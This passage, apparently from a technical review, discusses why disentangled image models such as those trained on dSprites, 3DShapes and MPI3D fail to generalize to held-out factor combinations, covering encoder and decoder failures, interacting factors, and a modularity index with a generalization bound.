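| A range of one factor | 0.82 | 31.73 | 19,138.82 |

The held-out error in the top row is lower than the training error, presumably because the held-out images are easier to draw. Errors on different sets of images are therefore not strictly comparable, but the sevenfold increase in the middle row is too large to dismiss for that reason.

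A score of 0.71 may be too low to test the idea, but Montero and colleagues had already tested perfectly disentangled input in the reconstruction experiments. They removed the encoder and gave a decoder the true factor values. This decoder had a lower error than the full models but still failed to draw the missing pairs, so the failure must have come from how the decoder used its input.

### Encoders that misplace new combinations

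A second paper asked whether encoders also fail. Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in Latent Space*, used a similar redrawing task to train more strongly disentangled models. The network encoded both images, then combined the two vectors as

z(output) = (1 − c) ⊙ z(first) + c ⊙ z(second)

where ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate and c selects the coordinates for the requested factor. This is similar to the intervention that copies colour from one image into another, except that the network practises it throughout training. The models that the paper examined typically had disentanglement scores above 0.95.

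The training data left out squares on the right in dSprites, blue and purple pills in 3DShapes, and cylinders in half of the vertical positions in MPI3D. When tested on these combinations, the models usually got the position or colour right but the shape wrong, producing ellipses instead of squares, spheres instead of pills, and pyramids instead of cylinders.

Montero and colleagues then plotted the two coordinates that best predicted the relevant factors. The training combinations formed compact, well-separated groups, as their high scores suggested, so a plot of them alone would have looked like a success. But in dSprites and 3DShapes, the encoder placed the held-out combinations on top of familiar ones. In MPI3D the shift was smaller, though the held-out points were more scattered.

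Together, the two papers suggest that in these networks the encoder puts a new combination in the wrong place, and that the decoder can fail even when it receives the right position. Having both failures corresponds to the case in the table of interventions on held-out combinations where neither the real image nor the constructed embedding works. A high disentanglement score doesn't rule this out, because the score can be high when only the familiar combinations are well arranged.

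Other work has had better results. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) tested models trained on images in which pairs of factors were correlated, using combinations outside the training data, such as the smallest object size with the largest viewing angle. In its plots, the encoder placed these images sensibly among the familiar ones, and the decoder could draw them. The two plotted coordinates mixed the two factors, so the models were not fully disentangled, but they were regular enough to handle new combinations.

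The choice of factors may explain part of the difference. Size and viewing angle are ordered, so a network can handle a new pairing by continuing a smooth trend. Shape is unordered, and it was part of every missing pair in the 2022 experiments on dSprites, 3DShapes and MPI3D. The plots in the 2020 paper also come from models selected for their high disentanglement scores, so they don't show how often training gives this result.

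### When factors interact

Researchers have since looked for the conditions under which compositional representations help. The dot-drawing networks of Liang and colleagues (2025) received x and y as separate inputs but still mixed them in later layers, much as the decoder given the true factor values failed to use those values. In *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld assume a fixed, compositional representation and study how the statistics of the training data affect generalization in kernel models, which are simple enough to analyse mathematically.

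*TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still describes the link between disentanglement and compositional generalization as unclear. It focuses on tasks in which factors interact, so the effect of one depends on the value of another. The paper cites a 2024 study by Montero and colleagues in which highly disentangled models failed on new combinations of interacting factors.

The A/B grouping of the four objects is a simple example. Suppose that we train a linear output to predict it from every object except the blue circle, with a target of 1 for A (the red square and the blue circle) and −1 for B. On an additive code, the output for the blue circle must be

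s(red circle) + s(blue square) − s(red square) = −1 − 1 − 1 = −3

The network therefore predicts "B" with high confidence when the right answer is "A". The representation is fine, but the output layer can only add separate contributions from colour and shape, and in this task the two interact. As with the linear probes, training on all four objects would not help. A regularizer that makes the embeddings more additive could worsen performance on such a task, unless later layers can represent the interaction.

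This is a reason to test how a network uses its factors as well as how it arranges them. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *Circuit Modularity Predicts Compositional Generalization*, propose doing this with the Compositional Modularity Index, which uses interventions to measure how consistently a network's intermediate representations respond when one part of the input changes. They prove that if the index is at least M₀ on the training data, the generalization gap on new combinations exceeds the gap on ordinary test data by at most a constant times (1 − M₀), plus a statistical term.

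How useful this bound is depends on the constant. If the index is 0.9 and the constant is 5, the bound still allows an extra accuracy gap of 50 percentage points. The index is a measurement, not a regularizer, but an evaluator could calculate it for networks trained with and without a penalty, then check whether the networks with a higher index also do better on the held-out combinations.
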